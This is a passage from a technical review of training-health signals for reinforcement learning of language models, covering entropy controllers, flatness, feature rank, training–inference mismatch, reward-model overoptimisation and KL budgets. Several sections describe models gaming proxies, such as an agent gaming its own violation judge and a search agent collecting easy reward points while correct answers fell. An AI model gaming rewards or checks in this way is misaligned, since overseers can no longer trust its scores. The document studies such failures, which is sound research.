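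The warning against checks that an agent can game rests on weaker evidence. Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. This judge caught every violation, and about 6% of the violations it reported were false. When its judgement was used as the training penalty, the agent averaged about 0.94 violations per episode and had no task success. With the rule engine, it averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. Li and Shi call the rule engine decisive in every run, but its success rate had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which would result from complete success in one run and none in the other two.

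## Policy entropy, flatness and feature rank as control signals

A program can check each violation of a rule such as "no destructive commands", but most signals that engineers monitor during training are statistical and less closely tied to the model's health. Policy entropy is the best tested of these signals, because developers have added it to the objective, kept it above a minimum and held it near a target in similar training runs.

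If a policy π chooses action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), its entropy there is

entropy(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

In a language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and engineers average the entropy over all the tokens in a batch of responses. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, about 0.20 for a 95–5 split, and 0 when one token has a probability of 1.

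Developers usually train models to reason by comparing several attempts at the same problem, as Li and Shi did with their agents. With almost no entropy, the attempts are nearly identical and their scores rarely differ, so training stalls. Engineers call a rapid fall to this state "entropy collapse".

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, relate the change in entropy to two quantities. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action turned out than the average action. L(s, a) is the action's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability in that situation. For a small update, and if the gradients for different actions do not overlap,

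change in entropy ∝ −(average of A × L × π(a|s) over the policy's actions).

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.8 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.2, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The advantage is 0.2 for the right answer and −0.8 for the wrong one, and L is 0.28 and −1.11 respectively. The average in the formula is then 0.071, so entropy falls. If the unlikely answer is the right one, the average is −0.071 and entropy rises.

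Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort updates into four cases on the same principle:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Incorrect response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A capable model is usually right when it is confident, so the updates that lower entropy tend to outweigh the others. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by leaving some tokens out of training. Entropy was 0.015 without the tokens that had negative advantages and 0.88 without those that had positive ones.

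Formulas of this kind explain the direction of the change in entropy better than its size. Hao and colleagues derived a fuller version that also accounts for the entropy already present. Its estimates correlated at 0.39 to 0.42 with the changes they measured in three models. An earlier estimate, based on the covariance of advantages and log-probabilities, correlated at 0.05 or less.

Reusing each batch for several gradient steps, as PPO does, makes entropy fall faster. PPO and its relatives limit the change by clipping the updates, so a token stops contributing once the ratio of its new probability to its old one moves outside a set range. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch, though it could still fall by 89% over ten batches.

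Rounding can determine whether entropy rises or falls. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common training library rounded probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format, which changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. In one setting, entropy collapsed with the rounding but rose quickly once they removed it and trained in a more precise format. A controller that responded to the collapse with an entropy bonus would have restored entropy without fixing the numerical fault, an example of causal Goodhart.

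### A fixed bonus

The traditional remedy for falling entropy is to add entropy to the objective with a constant weight, as in J + λM. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried five weights while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*). At a weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually surged and the model collapsed, and this happened sooner with larger weights.

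A suitable weight may exist between 0.0001 and 0.0005, but it would not carry over to other runs. With a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. In an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse and gave better test scores than 0.001.

Shen (2025) explains in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* why the entropy bonus works worse for language models than for robots and games. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, but in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, nearly all are wrong at any given point. Shen's bound on the lost reward includes a term for the bias that the bonus introduces. If only one response is optimal, this term is λ·T·log N, where T is the length of the response and N is the size of the vocabulary. With λ = 0.0001, T = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the term is 1.15, more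 than the full reward of 1 for a correct answer. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound does not show that the bonus is harmless.

In a synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were. Shen's remedy measures entropy over only the most likely tokens. It raises the bonus's weight when this entropy is below a lower limit, reduces the weight when the entropy is above an upper limit, and keeps the weight within a fixed range.

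### A floor under entropy

He and colleagues trained their Skywork-OR1 models with a floor instead. The rule keeps a coefficient c, which starts at zero. At each training step:

1. If entropy is at or below 0.2, the bonus has weight c. Otherwise it has weight zero.
2. If entropy is below 0.2, c rises by 0.005 for the next step. If entropy is above 0.2, c falls by 0.005.

A single increase brings the weight to 0.005, ten times the smallest constant weight that made entropy surge. A weight this large is workable with the floor because the bonus disappears as soon as entropy passes 0.2. The rule therefore combines a multiplier with a shortfall penalty.

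The published formula has no lower limit for c. If entropy stayed above 0.2 for the first 40 steps, c would reach −0.2. If entropy then fell below the floor, the "bonus" would push it down further for the next 40 steps. He and colleagues define the weight as never negative, so their software presumably prevents this. A reimplementation should keep c itself from falling below zero, because limiting only the weight would leave the bonus off for those 40 steps.

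Robotics researchers made the same change from a fixed weight to a constraint years earlier. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded entropy with a fixed weight. A follow-up later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, required average entropy to stay above a minimum and adjusted the weight automatically, because the right weight differed between tasks and changed as the policy improved.

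He et al. tested their entropy floor on a run with four gradient steps per batch, where entropy had collapsed without it. The floor prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable, and they advise against using the method with that many steps. Entropy was stable enough with one or two steps per batch.

Removing the cause worked at least as well in their experiments. With one gradient step per batch and no entropy control, entropy declined slowly. After 2,700 training steps, the model averaged 69.2% on the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics contest), close to the score of their released 7-billion-parameter model.

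Jin and colleagues tested the floor on another 7-billion-parameter model, also with four updates per batch. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem:

| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
| Floor at 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05% | 72.12% |
| Floor at 0.366, the entropy before training | 0.309 | 45.35% | 73.75% |
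| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.54% | 70.95% |
| Less weight on positive advantages when entropy is below 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.66% | 73.19% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 43.96% | 73.80% |

The floor at 0.2 kept entropy at the intended level but lowered average accuracy by about two points. The higher floor did slightly better than no control. Neither threshold is obviously right, and 0.2 came from a different model. Under the higher floor, entropy fell sharply at first and then recovered, as expected with a weight that grows only after entropy drops below the floor.

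### Holding entropy near a target

Petrenko and colleagues measure policy entropy at the start of training and try to keep it at that level, raising it when it falls and lowering it when it rises. Their two main controllers are REPO-R and ADAPO.

REPO-R multiplies a positive advantage by 1 − ζ·log π and a negative one by 1 + ζ·log π, where π is the token's probability. With ζ = 0.05, a token of probability 0.01 gets 23% more credit in a correct response and 23% less blame in an incorrect one, while a near-certain token is almost unaffected. The controller doubles ζ whenever entropy is below its starting value and halves it whenever entropy is above. If ζ falls below 0.0001, it changes sign and pushes entropy down. The magnitude of ζ never exceeds 0.05.

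ADAPO changes only the clipping, using entropy to adjust the upper limit without adding entropy to the objective. A higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens in correct responses gain more probability, which raises entropy. DAPO, an existing method, fixes the allowed increase in a token's probability at 28% and the allowed decrease at 20%. ADAPO starts from the same values and multiplies the allowed increase by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when it is too high, keeping it between 20% and 32%.

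The clearest results come from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The model had 32 billion parameters, and each figure is the average of three runs. GRPO is a common variant of PPO, and RLOO takes a single gradient step per batch.

| Method | Change in entropy | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −57% | 67% | 46% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | +27% | 71% | 49% |
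| GRPO with REPO-R | +7% | 73% | 54% |
| DAPO | +298% | 73% | 52% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 78% | 58% |
| RLOO, no entropy control | −36% | 77% | 61% |

Both controllers improved on the methods they modify. But ADAPO had the best score on normal tasks with its entropy at twice the target, and RLOO did about as well while losing a third of its entropy. As in the Skywork experiments, using fresh data for each update was at least as good as correcting the signal. It is slower, though, because generation and training have to wait for each other.

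On the AIME problems, the controllers did not keep entropy at its target. With the 32-billion-parameter model, entropy ended 117% above its starting value under REPO-R and 198% above it under ADAPO. Average scores on the 2024 problems were 49% for REPO-R and 46% for ADAPO, compared with 51% for plain GRPO, whose entropy rose by 40%. ADAPO probably could not adjust its clipping far enough to stop the rise, since at its lower limit it clips exactly as GRPO does, and GRPO's entropy was also rising.

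The common advice against targets concerns quantities that the search always benefits from raising, whereas these methods aim for a particular entropy value and correct overshoot. Entropy needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because either a collapse or a surge can ruin a model. A mechanism that enforces only a floor switches off above it, so it does not correct a surge from other causes.

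### Whether entropy causes good results

Petrenko and colleagues argue that how entropy changes during training is more informative than its final value. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while runs that differed only in the last steps did about equally well. They also found that accuracy rose with the cumulative entropy up to each checkpoint. But cumulative entropy grows with every training step, and accuracy usually does too, so the two would rise together even if entropy had no effect. Comparing runs at the same step avoids this problem.

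The link between entropy and accuracy is inconsistent across benchmarks. Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy, which was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, 0.05 on the 2025 AIME, 0.63 on an instruction-following test and −0.89 on a programming test. A controller that selected for high entropy would therefore have tended to choose the models that were worse at programming.

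The results table suggests a narrower benefit, that higher entropy helps a model solve more problems at least once without necessarily raising its average accuracy. Two methods had almost the same average accuracy, 45.54% and 45.66%, with entropies of 0.017 and 0.187. But all four methods with entropy above 0.1 solved more problems at least once than the two with entropy below 0.02. The gaps are small, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the pattern makes sense because more varied attempts cover more possible solutions.

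Giving larger advantages to high-entropy tokens was meant to preserve entropy, but entropy ended slightly lower than in the run with no control. Hao and colleagues explain that high-entropy tokens change most in either direction, so amplifying their updates speeds up a decline that has already begun.

Experiments that change entropy deliberately give better evidence of cause. Jin and colleagues gave entropy a negative weight to speed up its collapse, and the model became more overconfident in both right and wrong answers. Positive weights reduced the overconfidence. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, models first trained with plain GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept exploring and did better. The methods differ in more than entropy, but the result supports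 using entropy as evidence that a model can still learn. Entropy is much weaker evidence of how good the model already is.

### Flatness

Another popular signal is the flatness of the loss around the current parameters. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Many researchers have expected flat solutions to do better on new data.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can change even when the function a network computes stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

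Consider a network with one unit, whose incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ are both positive. It should output 1 when its input is 1, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 gives zero loss, and the curvature there in the steepest direction is w₁² + w₂². A network with both weights equal to 1 computes the same function as one with weights 10 and 0.1, but the curvature is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second.

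A gate that required a curvature below 50 would accept one of these networks and reject the other. A search that maximised flatness could cut the curvature fiftyfold by rescaling alone. The flaw is in the measurement, so using flatness as a constraint instead of a target does not avoid it.

The measurement can be repaired by changing each weight by a small percentage instead of a small amount, which makes the curvature in the example 2 for both networks. But a measure unaffected by rescaling may still be a poor indicator of health. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that, in modern networks, such measures correlated more strongly with training settings like the learning rate than with performance on new data. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data unlike the training set.

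Yet training for flatness often works. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that minimises the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of the parameters, which improved accuracy on many image benchmarks. This is an exception to the advice against using signals as targets, though flatness may not be the reason for the gains. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) reports cases in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but these algorithms still find solutions that generalise well. Training for flatness can therefore be useful even if flatness is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting models.

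### Feature rank

Feature rank measures how many independent directions a network uses to represent its inputs. Engineers collect the last hidden layer's outputs for many inputs in a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of their total. If the singular values are 50, 30, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, the largest three add up to 95% of the total and the largest four to 99.5%, so the effective rank is 4.

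Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn to predict future reward partly from their own earlier predictions. The effective rank of the networks' features fell during training, and the fall often accompanied poor performance on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues argued that the network loses the capacity to fit new predictions. Penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the feature matrix raised the rank and often improved results.

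Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues varied the training settings much more widely in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), using fixed datasets of past experience. The link between rank and performance appeared only in restricted settings and vanished in the larger sweeps. They concluded that other factors, such as the choice of settings, can affect both. The earlier penalty does not show whether rank itself affects performance either, because it also changes the size of the features.

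*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, including Gulcehre, 2024) revived part of the original concern. It found that rank also deteriorates in PPO agents, and that severe deterioration goes with a collapse in performance. This deterioration also weakened PPO's limit on policy changes. Adding a loss term that restrains changes in the features reduced the problem. The two findings are compatible if an extreme collapse in rank is harmful but moderate differences mean little.

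That would suit a low threshold better than a bonus for higher rank, because noise could also raise the rank: random features have almost full rank. A threshold still needs care, because rescaling affects rank as it affects flatness. Suppose two independent features are equally strong, so the effective rank is 2. Dividing one by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the other feature now accounts for 99.9% of their combined strength and the effective rank is 1. Scaling every feature to the same size before measuring rank removes this particular error.

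### Training–inference mismatch

Large language models usually run on two pieces of software during reinforcement learning. A fast inference engine generates the responses, and a training engine recomputes each token's probability for the update. Both engines use the same parameters, but they round and order their calculations differently, so the probabilities differ slightly. This gap is a promising health signal because developers do not set out to optimise it.

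*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch between training and inference probabilities as the standard deviation, across tokens, of the training probability divided by the inference probability. During training, the mismatch grew from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, but barely changed in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. A threshold tuned on one kind of model would therefore be of little use on the other.

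Rounding alone would not make the mismatch grow. Dong and colleagues argue that the mismatch gives some tokens too much weight in the update, which adds an unintended term to the objective. Training can increase that term by pushing the two sets of probabilities further apart, which distorts the weights further. To test this, they took a stable run and increased the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1. A 20% increase was enough to make the mismatch grow, and larger increases made it grow faster. Random changes that favoured no group of tokens did not make it grow.

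In these runs, the mismatch rose noticeably while entropy and gradient size still looked normal, so Dong and colleagues describe it as often the earliest sign of collapse. It is also less ambiguous than entropy, which fell in some of their failing runs and surged in others. But the early warning came from runs in which they had injected a fault in the token weights, and such a fault may affect the mismatch sooner than other faults would.

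In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such lead in ordinary models. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rose at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Part of the disagreement may come from the different type of model or from their different measure, which compared the engines' log-probabilities for whole responses.

Zhang and colleagues found an earlier warning in response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 100. They prove an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length multiplies the bound by nine. Their controller keeps the initial learning rate until 1.8 times the step of the jump, then halves it each time the same number of steps passes, down to a tenth of its initial value. The first cut came at step 204 for the 4-billion-parameter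 model and step 160 for an 8-billion-parameter one. In both, training stayed stable, the mismatch stayed low and peak accuracy improved.

This controller uses response length only to decide when to change a setting, so it doesn't reward the model for changing the length. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from observing a few runs, and the controller would never trigger for a model whose responses don't jump in length.

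Averages can also hide the few tokens behind a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to a few tokens in a response, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and only 0.01 in the training engine, while the probabilities of other tokens differed by about 0.001. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one gap of 0.4 raises the average gap only from 0.001 to 0.0014. A monitor that counts large gaps would catch it. Strict filters that kept such data out of training stopped the collapse, while other remedies had delayed it by only a few steps.

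## Capping a reward score before it stops tracking quality

A designer can train a model without rewarding its entropy or feature rank, but when the aim is a helpful answer or a natural conversation, often only a proxy is available to train on. The monitored signal M is then the quantity that training raises, so Or's externality condition cannot hold, and the controller can only limit how high M rises.

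The most common proxy of this kind is a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, while an overoptimised model scores well on both, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Testing an overoptimised model on new questions with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because they raise the score.

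### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

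With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, the curves are:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

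The last two rows follow from the first. The overoptimisation point is the proxy score at which quality peaks, and beyond it a higher M means lower quality.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell off more slowly. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, though its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

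Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall in quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Their comparison of the two methods suggests that a cap on the proxy score should carry over between methods better than a cap on divergence. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a divergence limit tuned for one is wrong for the other. The two gold-score curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

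Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a reward based on written grading criteria. On medical questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

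A cap on the total score can fail to catch a drop in quality when the reward has several parts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent was earning easy points in place of hard ones. A cap above 0.50 would never have taken effect.

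### Turning the peak into a threshold

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a separate threshold for each part of the reward. They first find the overoptimisation point of each score, which they call its proxy point, and then train a model to reach those points without going beyond them.

The test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next line. One score, METEOR, measured how closely its wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

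As their measure of true quality, they averaged three other measures of wording with three measures of variety. They chose this combination because both scores showed a Goodhart failure against it, and did not intend it as a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether thresholds help when quality peaks, but not how often that happens with real scores.

To locate the peak, Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on one score at a time with no limit on divergence, and recorded both scores and the true quality along the way. They fitted a surface to these records and took its highest point. The resulting thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then compared several ways of using them:

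| Method | Main objective | Requirement on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least the threshold |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At most the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Exactly the threshold |

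Making closeness (the negative of the KL divergence) the main objective reverses the usual arrangement, in which the score is the objective and divergence is limited. The model learns only because it must meet the score thresholds, since maximizing closeness alone would leave it unchanged. Once both scores reach their thresholds, raising them further would reduce closeness with no benefit. Requiring "at least the threshold" therefore sets a cap as well as a floor, as long as the constraint is binding.

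With two scores, one constraint may not bind. Under µ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its threshold, possibly because raising the METEOR score also raised the intent score. ξ-PPO can correct this because its multipliers can become negative, which pushes a score back down.

Over five random seeds, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the best text, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison with the fixed-weight methods was fair in one important respect, because Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best weights for each method from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds.

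All-PPO kept both scores below their caps but did worse than the other two constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, because its objective rewards higher scores while its constraints penalize them, and in one run the multipliers swung widely. If they are right, a cap works best when the main objective doesn't also reward raising the capped score.

ξ-PPO maintained its performance better than PPO when both were trained for three times as long, with three seeds. Fixed weights are tuned for a particular run length, and if training continues past it, they keep rewarding higher scores.

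### When the threshold is wrong

Moving both thresholds by 10% in either direction made ξ-PPO perform worse. With lower thresholds, quality rose faster at first because the model met them sooner and could start moving back towards the original model, but it levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training gave too little weight to keeping the model close to the original and pushed the scores past the point where they tracked quality.

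The higher thresholds were about 0.25 for METEOR and 0.53 for intent. They may have been out of reach, since models trained on a single score barely passed 0.23 for METEOR or 0.50 for intent in the published plots. A constraint that the learner cannot meet acts as an objective, because the multiplier keeps rewarding higher scores as long as the score is below the threshold.

Correlation between scores also moves the right thresholds. Suppose true quality is

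H = a + b − ½(a² + b²) − ½ab,

where a and b are two scores that partly reward the same thing. Training on a alone also raises b by half as much. Quality then peaks at a = 0.86, and by symmetry a run on b alone gives the same figure. But if both scores are at 0.86, H is only 0.61. The best joint setting is 0.67 for each, where H is 0.67. Thresholds found separately are too high here because each single-score run underestimates how much of the other score will be present. In the dialogue experiment, too, ξ-PPO did better with thresholds from the joint surface than with thresholds found one score at a time.

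All these methods need some access to true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Someone has to measure quality on both sides of the peak to locate it. Gao and colleagues' results imply that these measurements have to be repeated for a new reward model, since the peak depends on the model's size and training data.

Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training required with a variant that searches for thresholds during a single run. It trains towards one pair of thresholds, measures the true quality there, and chooses the next pair with the gradient-free Nelder–Mead method. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten exploratory runs and a final one. But the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair. In one example, it stopped at a local maximum.

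A developer who can measure true quality could instead stop training when it falls. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive, and a threshold seems to add little when there is only one score. With several scores that peak at different times, no single stopping time suits them all. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the constrained method to a single learned reward model but still needed a gold model to find the threshold.

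### Stopping early with a bound on the error

A designer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy is can set a stopping rule without measuring true quality. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive such a rule from geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Every policy is then a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward function is a direction in which total reward rises at a constant rate.

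If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving straight along the proxy raises both. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy, more slowly, but it may lower the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the true reward is φ + θ, so the step lowers the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The controller can check this condition without measuring the true reward, because cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of movement, as a fraction of the largest possible gain.

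With θ = 30°, the threshold sin θ is 0.5. A step at 50° to the proxy is safe because it achieves 64% of the largest possible gain, which is above the threshold. Training should stop before a step at 70°, which achieves only 34%.

The rule guarantees that no true reward within θ of the proxy falls at any step before the stop. If the proxy's gain per unit of movement shrinks throughout training, the stopping point is also the best point on the path in the worst case. Overestimating θ only makes training stop sooner, but if θ is too small, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

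Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments such as grid worlds. Without it, the true reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the other 80.7% of cases the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only reduce it. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule is most useful when the proxy is already good or when any decline in the true reward would be unacceptable.

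This method would be difficult to apply to a language model because the controller would have to estimate how often the model takes every action in every situation. The designer would also still need some evidence about true quality to set θ.

### What a KL budget limits

A penalty on divergence from the original model was still the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A fixed limit on divergence has the same purpose of keeping the model's answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

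Wahi states what such a limit guarantees when the proxy's error is bounded. If the error on any answer lies within a range of width W, the average error can change by at most

W·√(KL/2)

from its value under the original model. For a proxy and a true reward that both run from 0 to 1, W is at most 2. A divergence of 0.02 then limits the change to 0.2. At a divergence of 2, which best-of-n reaches with about 20 samples, the limit is 2 and excludes nothing. The bound also concerns only the disagreement between the proxy and the truth, so quality can fall while the bound holds.

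Quality can even fall from the first step of optimisation. In an example with five possible answers, Wahi gives a worthless answer a probability of 50% and a proxy score of 0.9. True reward starts at 0.31 and declines immediately, so the best budget is zero. If the proxy overrates only rare answers, true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then drops. The size of the budget matters less here than how likely the overrated answers were before optimisation.

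The effect of a divergence budget also depends on whether it is measured per token or per answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and found that accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If those figures covered whole answers, the two accuracies could differ by at most 8 points under the same inequality. The test had only 84 questions, so noise may explain part of the drop, but the log probably shows an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, 0.007 per token adds up to about 2, so a budget that looks tiny in the log can allow a large change in behaviour.

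Sources disagree about whether a penalty does more than stop training sooner. Lambert states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it affected quality much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

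A larger budget makes sense when the reward model has learned from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, for normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pN))).

K is the KL budget, N is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pN), extra divergence cannot raise the limit on the possible gain. The paper therefore recommends that K grow with log(pN). Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles log(pN) and raises the largest possible gain by about 40%.

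Aouad and colleagues checked the growth with N using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a language model, so the advice on budgets remains untested for reinforcement learning.

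### Arguments for a limit in principle

All the limits so far depend on some knowledge of the proxy's error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI will not have this knowledge and should limit optimisation anyway. Its argument has three steps:

1. A trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because its capacity, data and training time are all finite.
2. The objective never captures the developers' intent exactly, because people cannot write their preferences down in full.
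3. Whether the resulting gap becomes harmful under strong optimisation depends on how often it takes extreme values, which nobody can measure without a formal statement of the intent.

It is impossible to predict when the reward score will stop tracking quality, so the paper recommends stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third supports caution but not the paper's further claim that harmful failure is a plausible default, because its theorems cover particular families of distributions and real errors may not belong to the harmful ones. The recommended safety margin is also hard to set, because it has to be measured from the breaking point and, by the paper's own argument, nobody knows where that is. Developers can still look for it by having people check quality during training, but this is less reassuring for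 a system whose failures cannot be undone, which is the paper's main concern.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues for limiting capability instead. Under its theorem, a safe proxy must carry an amount of information about the true reward that is at least the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose, averaged over the environments it might face.

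The minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose performance must reach 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, optimising an unrelated reward would give about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The first factor is then 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is less than many training datasets. The paper's prohibitive figure comes from assuming that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

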